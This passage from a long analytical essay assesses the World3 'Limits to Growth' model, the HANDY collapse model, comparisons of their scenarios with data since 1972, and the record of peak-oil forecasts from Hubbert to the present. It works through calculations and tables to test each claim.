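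Forrester was right about that comparison, and the original charge does not fit World3 well. The Meadows team drew on data for relationships such as the link between diet and life expectancy, and steel use at different incomes. By 1992 Nordhaus himself made the milder complaint that the team had not estimated its equations statistically, though it seemed to have calibrated some of them. The original charge still has force for pollution, because the team had hardly any global data on how pollution affects lifespan. Its "best guess" was that ten times the 1970 level would have almost no effect and a hundred times would have a large one. The team tried several curves, and none changed the overall pattern. Even so, pollution ends growth in the doubled-resources run, so that result depends on one of the least certain parts of the model.

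A more serious problem is that World3 has no prices. In a market, scarce copper becomes expensive, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to aluminium, and mining companies look for more. In the farming district example, a rising water price would give farmers an early reason to stop drilling, before the reservoir was empty. Defenders can answer that World3 captures some of this indirectly, since capital moves into mining and farming when resources or food run short, but its manufacturers cannot switch materials because the model treats all resources as one stock. In the standard run, resource use per person depends only on income, rising steeply and then levelling off at a very high rate.

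Nordhaus showed how much substitution and technical progress could change the result. In his simple growth model, labour accounts for 60 percent of production, capital for 20 percent, and land and natural resources for 10 percent each. Population grows by 1 percent a year on a fixed amount of land, while resource use falls by 0.5 percent a year. To keep income per person from falling, general technology has to improve by

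0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

where 0.2 is the combined share of land and resources, and 0.1 is the share of resources alone. Rich countries had historically managed 1 to 2 percent. Even if resource use fell by 5 percent a year, the required rate would be only 0.7 percent. Below the required rate, living standards decline until society dies out, and above it they rise forever.

This calculation assumes that labour and capital can always replace resources, while World3 largely assumes that they cannot. If every unit of output needs some minimum amount of a resource, and technology cannot reduce that minimum, output must eventually fall as fast as the resource supply. Nordhaus accepts this, and says that prices can signal an absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it. He concludes that the dispute is about facts, such as how far one input can replace another, and that neither side's model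 can establish them.

### Fixed relationships and world averages

World3 keeps the same relationships between its variables throughout a run, even after the collapse has begun. Nebel and colleagues, who support the model's general message, think this makes it useless to draw conclusions from the curves beyond their turning points, because people would reorganize their economies in a crisis. The Meadows team likewise wrote in 1972 that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends. If both teams are right, World3 can support a claim that growth will stop, but it can't show how far or how fast population would fall afterwards, which distinguishes a collapse from stagnation.

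World3 also uses averages for the whole world. These can hide a local disaster, such as the 1974 famine in Bangladesh, when people starved in a year of relatively plentiful food. They can also make a global collapse look too simultaneous. Countries would reach their limits at different times, so some could export food or copy what had worked elsewhere, though a crisis in a major exporter could also spread to other countries.

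### Does the pattern survive small changes?

The modellers generally reply to all these criticisms that the pattern matters, not the dates. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) argues that the structure of the feedback loops largely determines whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, while the exact numbers affect only the timing.

P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh tested this in 1976 and found that World3 was very sensitive to small changes in its constants. Changing three constants in the capital sector by 10 percent each, starting in 1975, averted the collapse. The round numbers used earlier suggest why. Capital grew by 3.4 percent a year because investment of 10.6 slightly exceeded wear of 7.1. Growth drops to about 0.4 percent a year if each unit of output needs 10 percent more capital, capital wears out 10 percent sooner, and consumers take 47 percent of output instead of 43 percent,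 leaving less to invest. Three small errors that all slow growth can therefore nearly stop it, and without rapid growth there is little overshoot.

The changes altered the pattern as well as the dates, so it is not enough for defenders to say that the dates do not matter. A better defense is that an economy that barely grows is close to the stabilized world, so avoiding collapse in this way agrees with the book's argument that growth is the danger. That is true, but anyone using World3 to forecast a collapse still has to know several constants to within about 10 percent. Nebel and colleagues found overshoot and collapse in all their recalibrated versions, but they adjusted constants to fit past data and did not search for plausible values that would avoid a collapse.

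Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, warn against building and testing a model for one purpose, such as exploring ideas, and then using it for another, such as prediction. The Meadows team was inconsistent about the purpose of its runs. It wrote that none of them was a prediction, but also that without major change in the present system, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The runs are scenarios, but the second statement is a conditional forecast with a deadline of about 2072.

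### HANDY

World3 has about 150 variables, so it is hard to see which assumptions cause a collapse. The Human and Nature Dynamics model (HANDY), which Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published in 2014, is small enough to make this clear. It divides the population into commoners, who produce all the wealth, and elites, who live off it. They found that the modeled society can collapse either because people exhaust nature or because elites take so much that the commoners starve, and then the elites starve too.

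Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, published a version that drops the two classes and adds a stock of non-renewable resources. Leaving out waste, its equations for the yearly changes are

- population: x′ = (α − βe^(−λr))x
- renewable nature: y′ = y(C − y) − hxy/(x + y)
- stored reserves: z′ = hxy/(x + y) + gxw/(x + w) − Bx
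- non-renewable resources: w′ = −gxw/(x + w)

r is reserves per person, z/x. The population grows when r is high and shrinks when it is low. C is the level nature would reach if left alone, h is the most one person can extract from nature in a year, g is the same for non-renewable resources, and B is consumption per person. The units of time are arbitrary, so a "year" is not a calendar year.

For a society to last, h must be greater than B but less than B + C. The upper limit matters because people who extract too effectively can destroy the renewable nature they live on. If people consume more than they can extract from renewable nature, non-renewable resources make up the difference until they run out, and then the population dies out. A larger initial stock of non-renewable resources raises the peak population and delays the collapse but does not prevent it. With C and h both at 1, consumption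 of 1.5 leads to collapse, while at 0.6 the population survives and nature settles at 60 percent of its natural level. At 1.05 the population declines so slowly that it could appear stable for a long time.

Meeting both conditions is not always enough. In one run that meets them, temporary resources let the population grow too large, and it depletes nature and dies out before it can stabilize. Cutting extraction late in that run saves nature but not the population. Cutting consumption as well at that point saves both, but making the same cuts slightly later fails. Once the smaller population is stable, it can return to its earlier rates of extraction and consumption without another collapse.

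Lasting damage to nature makes collapse more likely. When C fell as population rose and never recovered, a society that would otherwise have survived a severe crisis died out. When C could recover, even after a delay, the society survived. The abstract says that permanent damage "inevitably" causes collapse, which is too strong, because in one of the paper's other cases the population dies out only if the damage is severe.

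Badoual and colleagues think World3's complexity casts considerable doubt on its long-term predictions, and they don't claim to predict the real world's future themselves. A simple model can be wrong too. Economists built a well-known two-variable model to explain a population crash on Easter Island in the 1600s. The model produces a collapse, but Badoual and colleagues report that recent research has refuted the story of that crash.

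HANDY's population equation is its most doubtful assumption for a modern society. Richer people in the model have lower death rates but the same birth rate, so prosperity always makes the population grow faster. World3 is more realistic here, because its birth rate falls as incomes rise. HANDY also has no technical progress, so its people never learn to live better with fewer resources.

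## How the Limits to Growth scenarios compare with the data since 1972

The world economy is still growing in 2000 in every run in *The Limits to Growth*, so the absence of a collapse in the twentieth century can't count against the book. Critics have often claimed, wrongly, that it predicted a collapse before 2000 or that the world would run out of key resources by then. The United Nations Environment Programme repeated the claim in 2002.

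The Meadows team calibrated World3 on data from 1900 to 1970, so comparing the runs with later data is a better test. Several researchers have done this, and they disagree about which scenario fits best. As before, collapse means a lasting fall in both world population and industrial output.

### Turner's comparisons

Turner, then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, published the first full comparison in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008). He compared three of the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000. The table shows the percentage by which each run was above or below the data in 2000, with a range where he used more than one estimate.

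| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 |
| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 |

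The standard run is clearly the closest to the data, although its perfect score for population is partly luck, because its birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled out. The other two runs fit badly mainly because nobody carried out the policies they assume. For example, the comprehensive-technology run doubles crop yields in 1975, so by 2000 it has twice as much food per person as the real world. Turner accepts that his comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model. The comparison shows that the world had not taken either of the other two paths by 2000, but it doesn't show that the standard run's path ends in collapse.

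Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the data to 2010, but his industrial output figures stopped in 2007, just before the financial crisis. The standard run still fitted best. In that run, industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015, death rates rise from about 2020, and the population shrinks by half a billion people a decade from about 2030. Turner concluded that a collapse might begin within ten years, or might already have begun. He also repeated the 1976 experiment in which small changes to three constants seemed to avert the collapse, and found that the changes only delayed it.

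Turner then checked real data for the mechanism behind the model's collapse. In the standard run, industry shrinks because resource extraction takes up more and more of its capital. For oil, he estimated that share from the energy return on investment, the energy obtained for each unit of energy used in extraction. The share is roughly one divided by the return, so the returns of 10 to 20 he cites imply a share of 5 to 10 percent. World3 has similar values when half its resources are gone, and Turner takes the match as evidence that the mechanism is real. But 5 percent is also World3's starting share, so his estimate shows a small increase at most, while the collapse depends on a very large one. For extraction to take half of all capital, the return on oil would have to fall to about 2.

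### Measuring the error

Turner and the later researchers all use the normalized root mean square deviation, or NRMSD, to measure how far a run is from the data:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − observed)²) ÷ average of observed

Suppose the observed values in three successive years are 100, 110 and 120, and the model gives 100, 115 and 132. The errors are 0, 5 and 12. Their squares average 56.3, and the square root of that is 7.5. Dividing by the average observed value, 110, gives an NRMSD of 0.068, so the model is typically off by about 7 percent.

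This works only if the model and the data use the same units, and World3 uses its own units for some variables, such as pollution. Turner therefore rescaled the data to match the model in a chosen year. Nebel and colleagues instead compared yearly growth rates for industrial output, food, pollution, resources and services. Comparing growth rates makes errors look much larger. In the example, the observed values grow by 10 percent and then 9.1 percent, while the model's grow by 15 and 14.8 percent. The NRMSD of the growth rates is 0.56, eight times the NRMSD of the values. The 2023 study's errors of 0.02 for population and 0.8 for industrial output are therefore not comparable.

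### Why the best-fitting scenario changes

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used the 2004 version of World3 and added the doubled-resources run, which Turner had left out. She compared four scenarios with data on ten variables, mostly from 1990 to the late 2010s. A scenario earned a point for each variable where it was closest to the data and its errors were within set limits, and tied scenarios each earned a point. Comprehensive technology earned seven points, doubled resources earned six, the standard run earned four and stabilized world earned three. Two variables were inconclusive because every scenario exceeded at least one of the limits.

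Part of the change from Turner's result came from newer data. The article grew out of a master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*, which she published under her earlier surname (Branderhorst, 2020). The thesis also scored the 1972 runs that Turner had used. In his 2014 comparison, the standard run led comprehensive technology by six variables to three, but with data available in 2019 it trailed by three to four. By then the standard run had used up its resources far too quickly, leaving 27 to 45 percent less than the various estimates of what actually remained.

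The new version of the model also affected how well the comprehensive-technology run fits the data. In the 1972 run, the new technology arrives in 1975, and food and industrial output soon rise well above the data. The 2004 version introduces the technology only after 2000. Until then, the run is almost the same as the doubled-resources run, so it has had little time to diverge from the data.

Herrington's scoring also awarded points based on very small differences. On human welfare, all four scenarios were within 4 percent of the data. Only comprehensive technology earned the point, because its error in the rate of change was 40 percent, under the limit of 50 percent. The error was 62 percent for doubled resources and 67 percent for the stabilized world. These errors can vary widely between calculations. The standard run's error in the rate of change of deaths was 109 percent in the thesis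 and 12 percent in the article published later the same year.

In Nebel and colleagues' comparison, the standard run again fits the data better than doubled resources, with a total error of 0.3318 against 0.3474. The total is a weighted average over eight variables, and the ranking depends on industrial output, for which the standard run's error is 0.81 and that of doubled resources is 1.55. If industrial output is left out and the other weights stay the same, doubled resources has the lower total error. Herrington, who measured industrial output partly by investment in buildings and machinery, had found that doubled resources fitted that variable better.

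### What the proxies measure

Several of World3's variables don't exist in official statistics, so the researchers used proxies, measurable quantities that should move in a similar way. Pollution is the hardest to represent because in the model it includes every long-lived substance that harms people or crops. Turner used only the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, as did Nebel and colleagues, while Herrington added discarded plastic. Pollution in her standard run was 64 percent too high compared with the carbon dioxide data and 20 percent too low compared with the plastic data.

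Even if the carbon dioxide curve matched the data perfectly, World3 could still underestimate the damage from pollution. In World3, pollution at 40 times its 1970 level shortens lives by a tenth. Turner measured carbon dioxide as the amount above 300 parts per million, which was about 26 in 1970. Forty times that would mean a concentration of more than 1,300 parts per million, about three times the present level. Climate scientists expect serious harm at much lower concentrations. Branderhorst therefore considers the model's damage from pollution too low to represent climate change.

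For resources, Turner assumed that metals were practically unlimited and counted only energy. His low and high estimates of the original energy supply left 76 and 91 percent of it unused in 2000. The low estimate agrees best with the standard run and the high one with comprehensive technology, so we can't tell which scenario fits better without knowing how much fuel there was originally. Nebel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing yearly growth in fossil fuel consumption. But consumption would fall if solar and wind power replaced coal, as it would if fossil fuels were running out, so this measure can't distinguish a successful energy transition from depletion.

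Some of the proxies for services have a different weakness, which is that they have an upper limit. Turner used electricity consumption and literacy, which differed by some 20 percent by 2000. Literacy cannot rise above 100 percent, so its growth slows as more people learn to read. The education index that Nebel and colleagues used is also capped. Slower growth in literacy or the index could be mistaken for the slowdown that precedes a peak in World3.

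### The 2023 recalibration

Nebel and colleagues also tried to improve the fit by changing 35 of the model's constants, which they considered adjustable. A computer program tried 60 values for each constant, at first between 50% and 150% of its starting value, and kept the one that gave the lowest total error before moving to the next. It repeated the whole process until the error stopped falling. The table compares the result with the two original runs. Lower numbers mean a better fit.

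| Variable | Standard run | Doubled resources | Recalibrated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 1.546 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 0.991 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.387 | 0.337 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 1.010 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
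| Weighted total | 0.332 | 0.347 | 0.272 |

The total error fell by 18 percent, mostly because industrial output, pollution and services fit better. Food and resources fit slightly worse than in the standard run, and the error for human welfare doubled. The worse fit for food and resources matters because resource shortages cause the collapse in the recalibrated run, and food shortages raise its death rate.

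Some of the new constants are impossible or very hard to believe. The labour participation fraction, the share of working-age people in the labour force, rose from 0.75 to 1.02, so the model has more workers than people of working age. The time needed to develop land for towns and industry fell from ten years to about six months. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116, which helps explain why pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run. The program could widen the range for any constant if that reduced the error, and it evidently had no limits to exclude values that make no sense.

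The largest change is probably the correction of a mistake. Nebel and colleagues report that the average lifetime of industrial capital rose from 2 years to about 15. But the lifetime in the original model is 14 years, and with a lifetime of 2 years industry could not have grown in the standard run. In the round numbers used earlier, industrial capital worth 100 produces about 33 in goods each year. If it lasted only two years, 50 would wear out annually, more than industry's entire output. The 2-year figure is most likely an error in the starting values or in the published table, and the search brought the constant back close to the Meadows team's value.

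A more basic problem is that the researchers used the same fifty years of data to choose the constants and to judge the fit. With 35 adjustable constants and eight data series, the overall fit was almost certain to improve. A stricter test would have fitted the constants to data up to, say, 1995 and checked the model against the following 25 years. Turner's comparison with the 1972 runs is better in this respect, because the Meadows team published those runs before the events.

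The search also failed to determine the constant that matters most, the size of the original resource stock. Starting from the standard run's value, it ended slightly below that value. Starting from twice the standard value, it ended about 30 percent above the standard value, with a slightly lower total error. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have found a local minimum, meaning a set of constants that no small change improves, though a better set exists elsewhere. All their versions of the model still collapse, but the data up to 2020 can hardly show when resources will run short if they cannot establish how large the stock is.

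### Why a good fit says little about the decline

All these comparisons cover a period when nearly everything in the scenarios was growing. The 2004 versions of the scenarios barely diverge before 2020, as Herrington's percentage errors for the latest available year show. The two figures for industrial output come from different proxies.

| Variable | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
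|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Food per person | −15 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Industrial output per person | −11, 3 | −7, 13 | −6, 13 | −9, 2 |
| Human welfare | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ecological footprint | 15 | 19 | 18 | 13 |

Two of these scenarios end in collapse, one in moderate decline and one in stability, yet all four fit the data about equally well. The stabilized world scenario fits best for food and for the ecological footprint, which measures how much productive land people's consumption requires. That scenario assumes that from 2002 the world limits industrial output per person and prioritizes education and health, which did not happen. Because a scenario with false assumptions and no collapse fits this well, the standard run's fit is weak evidence for the collapse it projects.

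The farming district with the underground reservoir had the same difficulty. In year 5 it had 122 wells whether the farmers learned of the falling water level promptly or late. Data from the real district at that point would have fit both cases perfectly, though in one the number of wells was about to level off and in the other the farmers were about to empty the reservoir.

Turner argues that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would have spread to the others and spoiled the model's fit to the data. This is fair for relationships that were active during the growth phase, such as the link between income and birth rates. But a fit up to 2010 cannot test the relationships that drive the collapse, because they had hardly any effect by then. The most important is the steep rise in the cost of extraction once less than half the resources remain.

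A few variables had already begun to turn in the model, but the real data did not follow. Herrington's measure for the rate of change falls below −100 percent when the model moves in the opposite direction from the data. For food per person, the measure was between −193 and −342 percent, because food was falling in all four scenarios while the real supply was still rising. The standard run also had welfare falling and industrial output per person almost flat, while both rose in the data. These early turning points are more informative than the decades in which the model and the data both grew, and they count against the standard run in particular.

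### Does World3 beat a null model?

These researchers compared the World3 scenarios only with one another, not with a null model such as "the trend continues", so their comparisons can show which scenario is best but not whether any is good.

A null model that continues the growth of the late 1960s predicts population nearly as well as World3's standard run. World population was then growing by about 72 million people a year. Continuing that increase from 1970 gives about 5.9 billion people in 2000, 4 percent below the actual figure, while the standard run was almost exactly right. The standard run beat the null model by much more on industrial output per person, which the Meadows team reported had been growing by about 5 percent a year in the mid-1960s. At that rate, output per person would have more than quadrupled by 2000. It less than doubled, and the standard run was within 15 percent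 of the actual figure. A null model based on the slower average growth since 1900 would have come closer than the standard run, but the Meadows team deserves some credit for not extending the boom of the 1960s.

A model in which food per person never changed would have an NRMSD for growth rates of at least 1, and higher if real growth varied a lot from year to year. The three runs in the 2023 study scored between 0.99 and 1.11 for food, so by this rough check they were not clearly better at predicting yearly changes than assuming no change.

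In the 1972 standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply after 2015. Actual output per person kept rising, so the null model fits the data from that period much better than the standard run does.

### The 2024 to 2030 window

Nebel and colleagues write that the recalibrated run collapses between 2024 and 2030, though they warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable. The window is still worth testing because they chose the constants to represent the real world. If the forecast fails, nobody can excuse it by saying that the world followed different assumptions.

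They also thought that the data already showed signs of a turn. Human development had fallen from 2019, the education index had fallen in 2021, and in 2020 the world death rate had risen for the first time since 1964. These changes coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and they noted that World3 can't reproduce short crises of that kind. Later figures from United Nations agencies fit the pandemic explanation much better.

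| Measure | In the recalibrated run | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | At its peak in about 2023, then a steep fall | Manufacturing output per person was about 16 percent higher in 2023 than in 2015, and rose again in 2024 |
| Food supply | A peak a few years later than in the standard run, then a steep fall | Just under 3,000 calories per person per day in 2022, a record, followed by a record cereal harvest of about 3 billion tonnes in 2025 |
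| Human development | Falling | Fell in 2020 and 2021, then reached a new high in 2023 |
| Death rate | Rising as food runs short | Rose from about 7.5 per 1,000 people in 2019 to almost 9 in 2021, and was back to about 7.6 by 2023 |

The United Nations has called the recovery in human development unusually weak, and hunger is more common than it was in the mid-2010s. Hunger can rise even when food is plentiful, as it did in Bangladesh in 1974. The death rate may rise slowly in the coming years simply because the world's population is ageing, so life expectancy is a better guide to whether conditions are getting worse. By 2023, life expectancy was above its 2019 level.

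Most of these figures stop at or near the start of the window, so they show that the decline had not begun by 2023 but cannot rule out a collapse by 2030. A one-year fall in industrial output would not confirm a collapse, since output also fell in 2009 and 2020 and soon recovered. A reasonable test would be to compare industrial output per person in 2030 with its 2023 level, and to count the recalibrated run as having failed if output is higher.

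There is already some reason to expect the forecast of an imminent peak to fail. Industrial output per person peaked around 2010 in the 1992 version of the model and around 2015 in Turner's reading of the 1972 standard run. Nebel and colleagues (2023) thought the peak had just arrived. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, again puts it at about the present, with world population declining from around 2030. When researchers fit a model that must eventually peak to data that are still rising, the peak tends to land just after the data end, so each update can make a collapse look imminent without new evidence that it is.

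Warm also uses motor vehicle production as a proxy for the whole economy, which is a problem because vehicle production can level off once most people who can afford a car have one. The world made about 97 million vehicles in 2017 and fewer in each of the next several years, but manufacturing output per person kept growing.

### Earth4All

In 2022, for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*, a group that included Jorgen Randers, one of its authors, published a new model called Earth4All. Unlike World3, it divides the world into regions. It also adds measures of inequality and social tension and gives more attention to climate change.

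Its main scenarios contain no sharp declines, as Nebel and colleagues point out. In the pessimistic one, "Too Little Too Late", climate damage and social tension increase and average well-being gradually falls. In the optimistic one, "Giant Leap", large policy changes prevent this. A gradual fall in well-being could still involve great suffering, but it is not a collapse, meaning a rapid and large loss. Randers had already used another model in 2012 to forecast that world output and consumption would stagnate around the middle of the century and then decline. Herrington describes that decline as too mild to count as a collapse.

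## Forecasts that oil and metals would run out

World3's standard run ends in collapse because resources become too costly to extract. Other forecasters predicted shortages directly, without modelling the rest of the economy. Some divided known reserves by yearly use, and others fitted a curve to past production. Paul Ehrlich, whose famine forecasts had already failed, bet that metals would become more expensive. Most of these forecasts were about the supply of a single mineral, in one country or worldwide. Only a few forecasters predicted that a shortage would bring down industrial society.

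### How long reserves last

The simplest forecast of when a mineral will run out divides its reserves by annual production. At the start of 1956 the United States had proved reserves of 30 billion barrels of crude oil. It had produced 2.42 billion barrels in 1955, so its reserves-to-production ratio was about 12 years. But the country produced about 186 billion barrels between 1956 and 2021, more than six times its 1956 reserves.

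The ratio fails as a forecast because reserves are only a small part of the oil in the ground. Reserves include only the oil that companies have found and can extract profitably at today's prices with today's methods. A higher price or a cheaper way of drilling adds to reserves even if nobody finds a new field.

Companies also have little reason to find oil long before they need it. Exploration costs money now, and the profit comes later. For a company that wants a 10 percent return, a dollar of profit in 12 years is worth 32 cents today, and a dollar in 40 years is worth 2 cents. Suppose the industry tries to hold T years of output in reserve, and output P grows at a rate g. Each year it must replace the P barrels it extracted and add gTP more to keep up with growth, so it has to add

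P(1 + gT)

barrels. With T at 12 years and growth at 3 percent, that is 1.36 barrels for every barrel extracted. Reserves and output then rise together, and the ratio stays at 12 years.

In 1980, world oil reserves equalled about 30 years of output. They now equal about 50 years, although the world has extracted nearly twice the 1980 reserves in the meantime. Some of that increase is doubtful. Several members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised their official figures sharply in the 1980s with little explanation, and Canada and Venezuela later added huge deposits of tar-like oil. Iron ore reserves also grew. According to the Hoover Institution, the world had reserves of 19 billion tonnes in 1950, mined 37.6 billion tonnes over the next fifty years, and had 140 billion tonnes left in 2000.

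A steady ratio is very weak evidence of when a mineral will run out. It also doesn't prove that the mineral is plentiful, since companies could keep the ratio steady for a long time while each new deposit cost more to find.

### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, wanted a method that did not depend on current reserves. His 1956 paper, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, started from the total amount of oil a country would ever produce. Yearly production begins at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under its graph equals that total. Anyone who knows the total and the production so far can therefore sketch the rest of the curve.

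Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand. According to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, he formally based them on the logistic function only in 1982. Let Q be the oil produced so far, U the total that will ever be produced, and r the growth rate in the early years. At first, production grows in proportion to Q, because each discovery helps pay for the next and shows where to look. As the oil runs down, growth slows in proportion to the fraction still left, 1 − Q/U. Yearly production is then

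P = rQ(1 − Q/U)

This is zero when Q is zero and again when Q equals U. It is highest halfway between them, when half the oil has gone. Putting Q = U/2 into the formula gives the height of the peak:

highest P = rU/4

Solving the equation for Q as a function of time gives a symmetrical bell-shaped curve for production, and the number of years until the peak is

ln((U − Q)/Q) / r

Hubbert thought the United States would produce 150 billion barrels in total, and he also tried 200 billion. With the higher total and a growth rate of 6 percent, production would peak at 0.06 × 200/4 = 3 billion barrels a year. The country had produced 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956, so the peak would come about ln(147.5/52.5)/0.06 = 17 years later, in 1973. Hubbert's own curve reaches the same height in 1970.

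The table repeats the calculation for other totals that experts proposed at the time. Each row uses the growth rate that makes the curve match the actual output of 1955.

| Total US oil, billion barrels | Who proposed it | Growth rate | Peak year | Peak output, billion barrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Hubbert, main case | 7.1% | 1965 | 2.7 |
| 200 | Hubbert, upper case | 6.3% | 1973 | 3.1 |
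| 300 | US Department of the Interior, 1956 | 5.6% | 1984 | 4.2 |
| 590 | US Geological Survey, early 1960s | 5.1% | 2002 | 7.5 |

Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* gives the last figure and quotes a 1962 letter in which the Survey's Vincent McKelvey called it conservative. As in World3, doubling the resource delays the peak only modestly, by 19 years when the total goes from 150 to 300 billion barrels. Hubbert was right that nobody needed to know the total precisely to see that growth could not last long. But the estimates available to him differed by a factor of four, which is enough to move the peak from 1965 to the twenty-first century.

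### How the American forecast turned out

American oil production did peak in 1970, and Hubbert became famous for predicting it. That date came from his higher estimate of recoverable oil. His main estimate, 150 billion barrels, had put the peak in 1965. Production in 1970 was 3.5 billion barrels, about 17 percent above the 3 billion that Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* gives for the higher estimate. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil puts the difference at nearly 20 percent in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*.

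Output then fell for most of the next 38 years, though much more slowly than Hubbert expected. In 2000 it was 2.3 times his forecast, according to Smil. Part of the difference came from Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956 and supplied about a sixth of American crude in 2000.

Hubbert's forecast was much more accurate than assuming that production would keep growing. Growth of just 3 percent a year from 1955 would have brought production to about 9 billion barrels in 2000, when the real figure was about 2.1 billion. Assuming constant production would have been less accurate than Hubbert's forecast for 1970 but more accurate for 2000, because he predicted the turning point well but the decline poorly.

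Deming goes further and says that Hubbert's method was flawed from the start, because Hubbert himself had repeatedly written that a production curve could have "one or more maxima". If a second peak can follow the first, the early part of the curve can't show how much oil is left. Hubbert's own paper included the example of Illinois, which had a small oil boom after 1905 and then 25 years of decline. In 1937 companies began to search there with seismographs, and by 1940 production had reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. A single curve fitted in 1930 would have been badly wrong. Ohio, Hubbert's example of a simple rise and fall, had peaked in 1896 but produced more oil in 2019 than it had in the 1890s.

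Production can follow Hubbert's curve closely for reasons unrelated to exhaustion. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal whose production rose and fell almost exactly as the curve predicts. Production fell because customers switched to other fuels, and plenty of the coal is still in the ground.

### What shale did to the fixed total

American production began to rise again in 2009. It passed the 1970 record in 2018, and crude output reached 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to TMGM's *United States Oil output reaches unprecedented levels*. That is about 5 billion barrels a year, 40 percent above the 1970 peak. By the end of 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than Hubbert's upper estimate of total production, and it has produced nearly 20 billion since.

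The new oil came from shale and other rocks so dense that oil hardly flows through them. Companies drill down to the layer, turn the well sideways and follow the layer for a mile or more. They then pump in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the rock and the sand holds the cracks open, so the oil can reach the well. Geologists had long known that these rocks contained oil, but an ordinary vertical well produced too little of it to be worth drilling. (This is different from the "oil shale" that Hubbert listed separately in 1956. Oil shale contains a solid that producers must heat to make oil, and it still supplies very little.)

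Hubbert was right that the amount of oil in the earth's crust is effectively fixed, but his curve depends on how much of it people will extract. He estimated that amount by counting the oil "producible by methods now in use". He knew that companies were leaving about two thirds of the oil in their fields underground, and he expected better methods to recover some of it, but he thought this would make the decline gentler without changing the date of the peak. He was roughly right for about fifty years. Then a new method made so much more oil extractable that production climbed to a second, higher peak, as it had in Illinois.

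Hubbert's critics did not foresee this sequence either. The oil economist Richard Gonzalez wrote in 1957 that even 300 billion barrels might come to look conservative, and Deming credits him with being closer to the truth than Hubbert. Gonzalez was closer on the total, but anyone who had put 300 billion barrels into the logistic formula would have expected output to keep rising until 1984 and would have missed the decline of the 1970s.

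### Forecasts of a world peak

Hubbert also forecast a world peak in about 2000, assuming that the world would produce 1,250 billion barrels in total. The world has now used roughly 1,700 billion, although that figure includes liquids from natural gas, which he left out. President Carter told Americans in 1977 that world production could probably rise for another six or eight years. From the late 1990s, a group of retired petroleum geologists, including Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, predicted a peak within a few years. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist, predicted that the peak would fall on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005.

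The world produced about 101 million barrels of oil a day in 2025. This figure follows from Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?*, which puts American output, including liquids from natural gas, at 21.1 million barrels a day, or 20.9 percent of the total. Dalrymple (2026) reports that all the main energy sources, including oil, reached record highs that year. The table shows how far production in 2025 exceeded production in each year that had been forecast as the peak.

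| Forecast | When output would peak | Output in 2025 compared with that year |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | About 2000 | 35% higher |
| Campbell, 1997 | A plateau until 2008, then decline | About 20% higher |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Shortly after 2000 | About 30% higher |
| Duncan and Monnin, 2001 | 2006 | About 20% higher |
| Deffeyes | November 2005 | About 25% higher |
| Smith and Douglas-Westwood, 2002 | 2016 | About 10% higher |

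All six forecasts were wrong about total oil production. Three of them appear in *Three world oil forecasts predict peak oil production* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003), in which the engineer Richard Duncan tested his own forecast and two others. On average, production in these three forecasts fell by about 2.5 percent a year for twenty years after the peak. At that rate, production would have fallen from about 77 million barrels a day in 2003 to about 46 million in 2023, less than half of what the world produced that year.

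Duncan's main evidence was that 24 of the 44 largest oil-producing countries had already passed their peaks. One of them, the United States, is now the world's largest producer. Duncan acknowledged that his data also gave a reason to doubt a steep decline, since the combined output of those 24 countries had fallen by only 0.23 percent a year between 1978 and 1998.

World oil output is lower in 2026 because of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Between March and September, during and after the war, supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures summarized in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). By October it had recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day, on a wider definition of oil than the one in the table. The agency expects a record 108.1 million in 2027, according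 to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, 崔 (2026), *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*. If that forecast is badly wrong, 2025 could turn out to be the peak.

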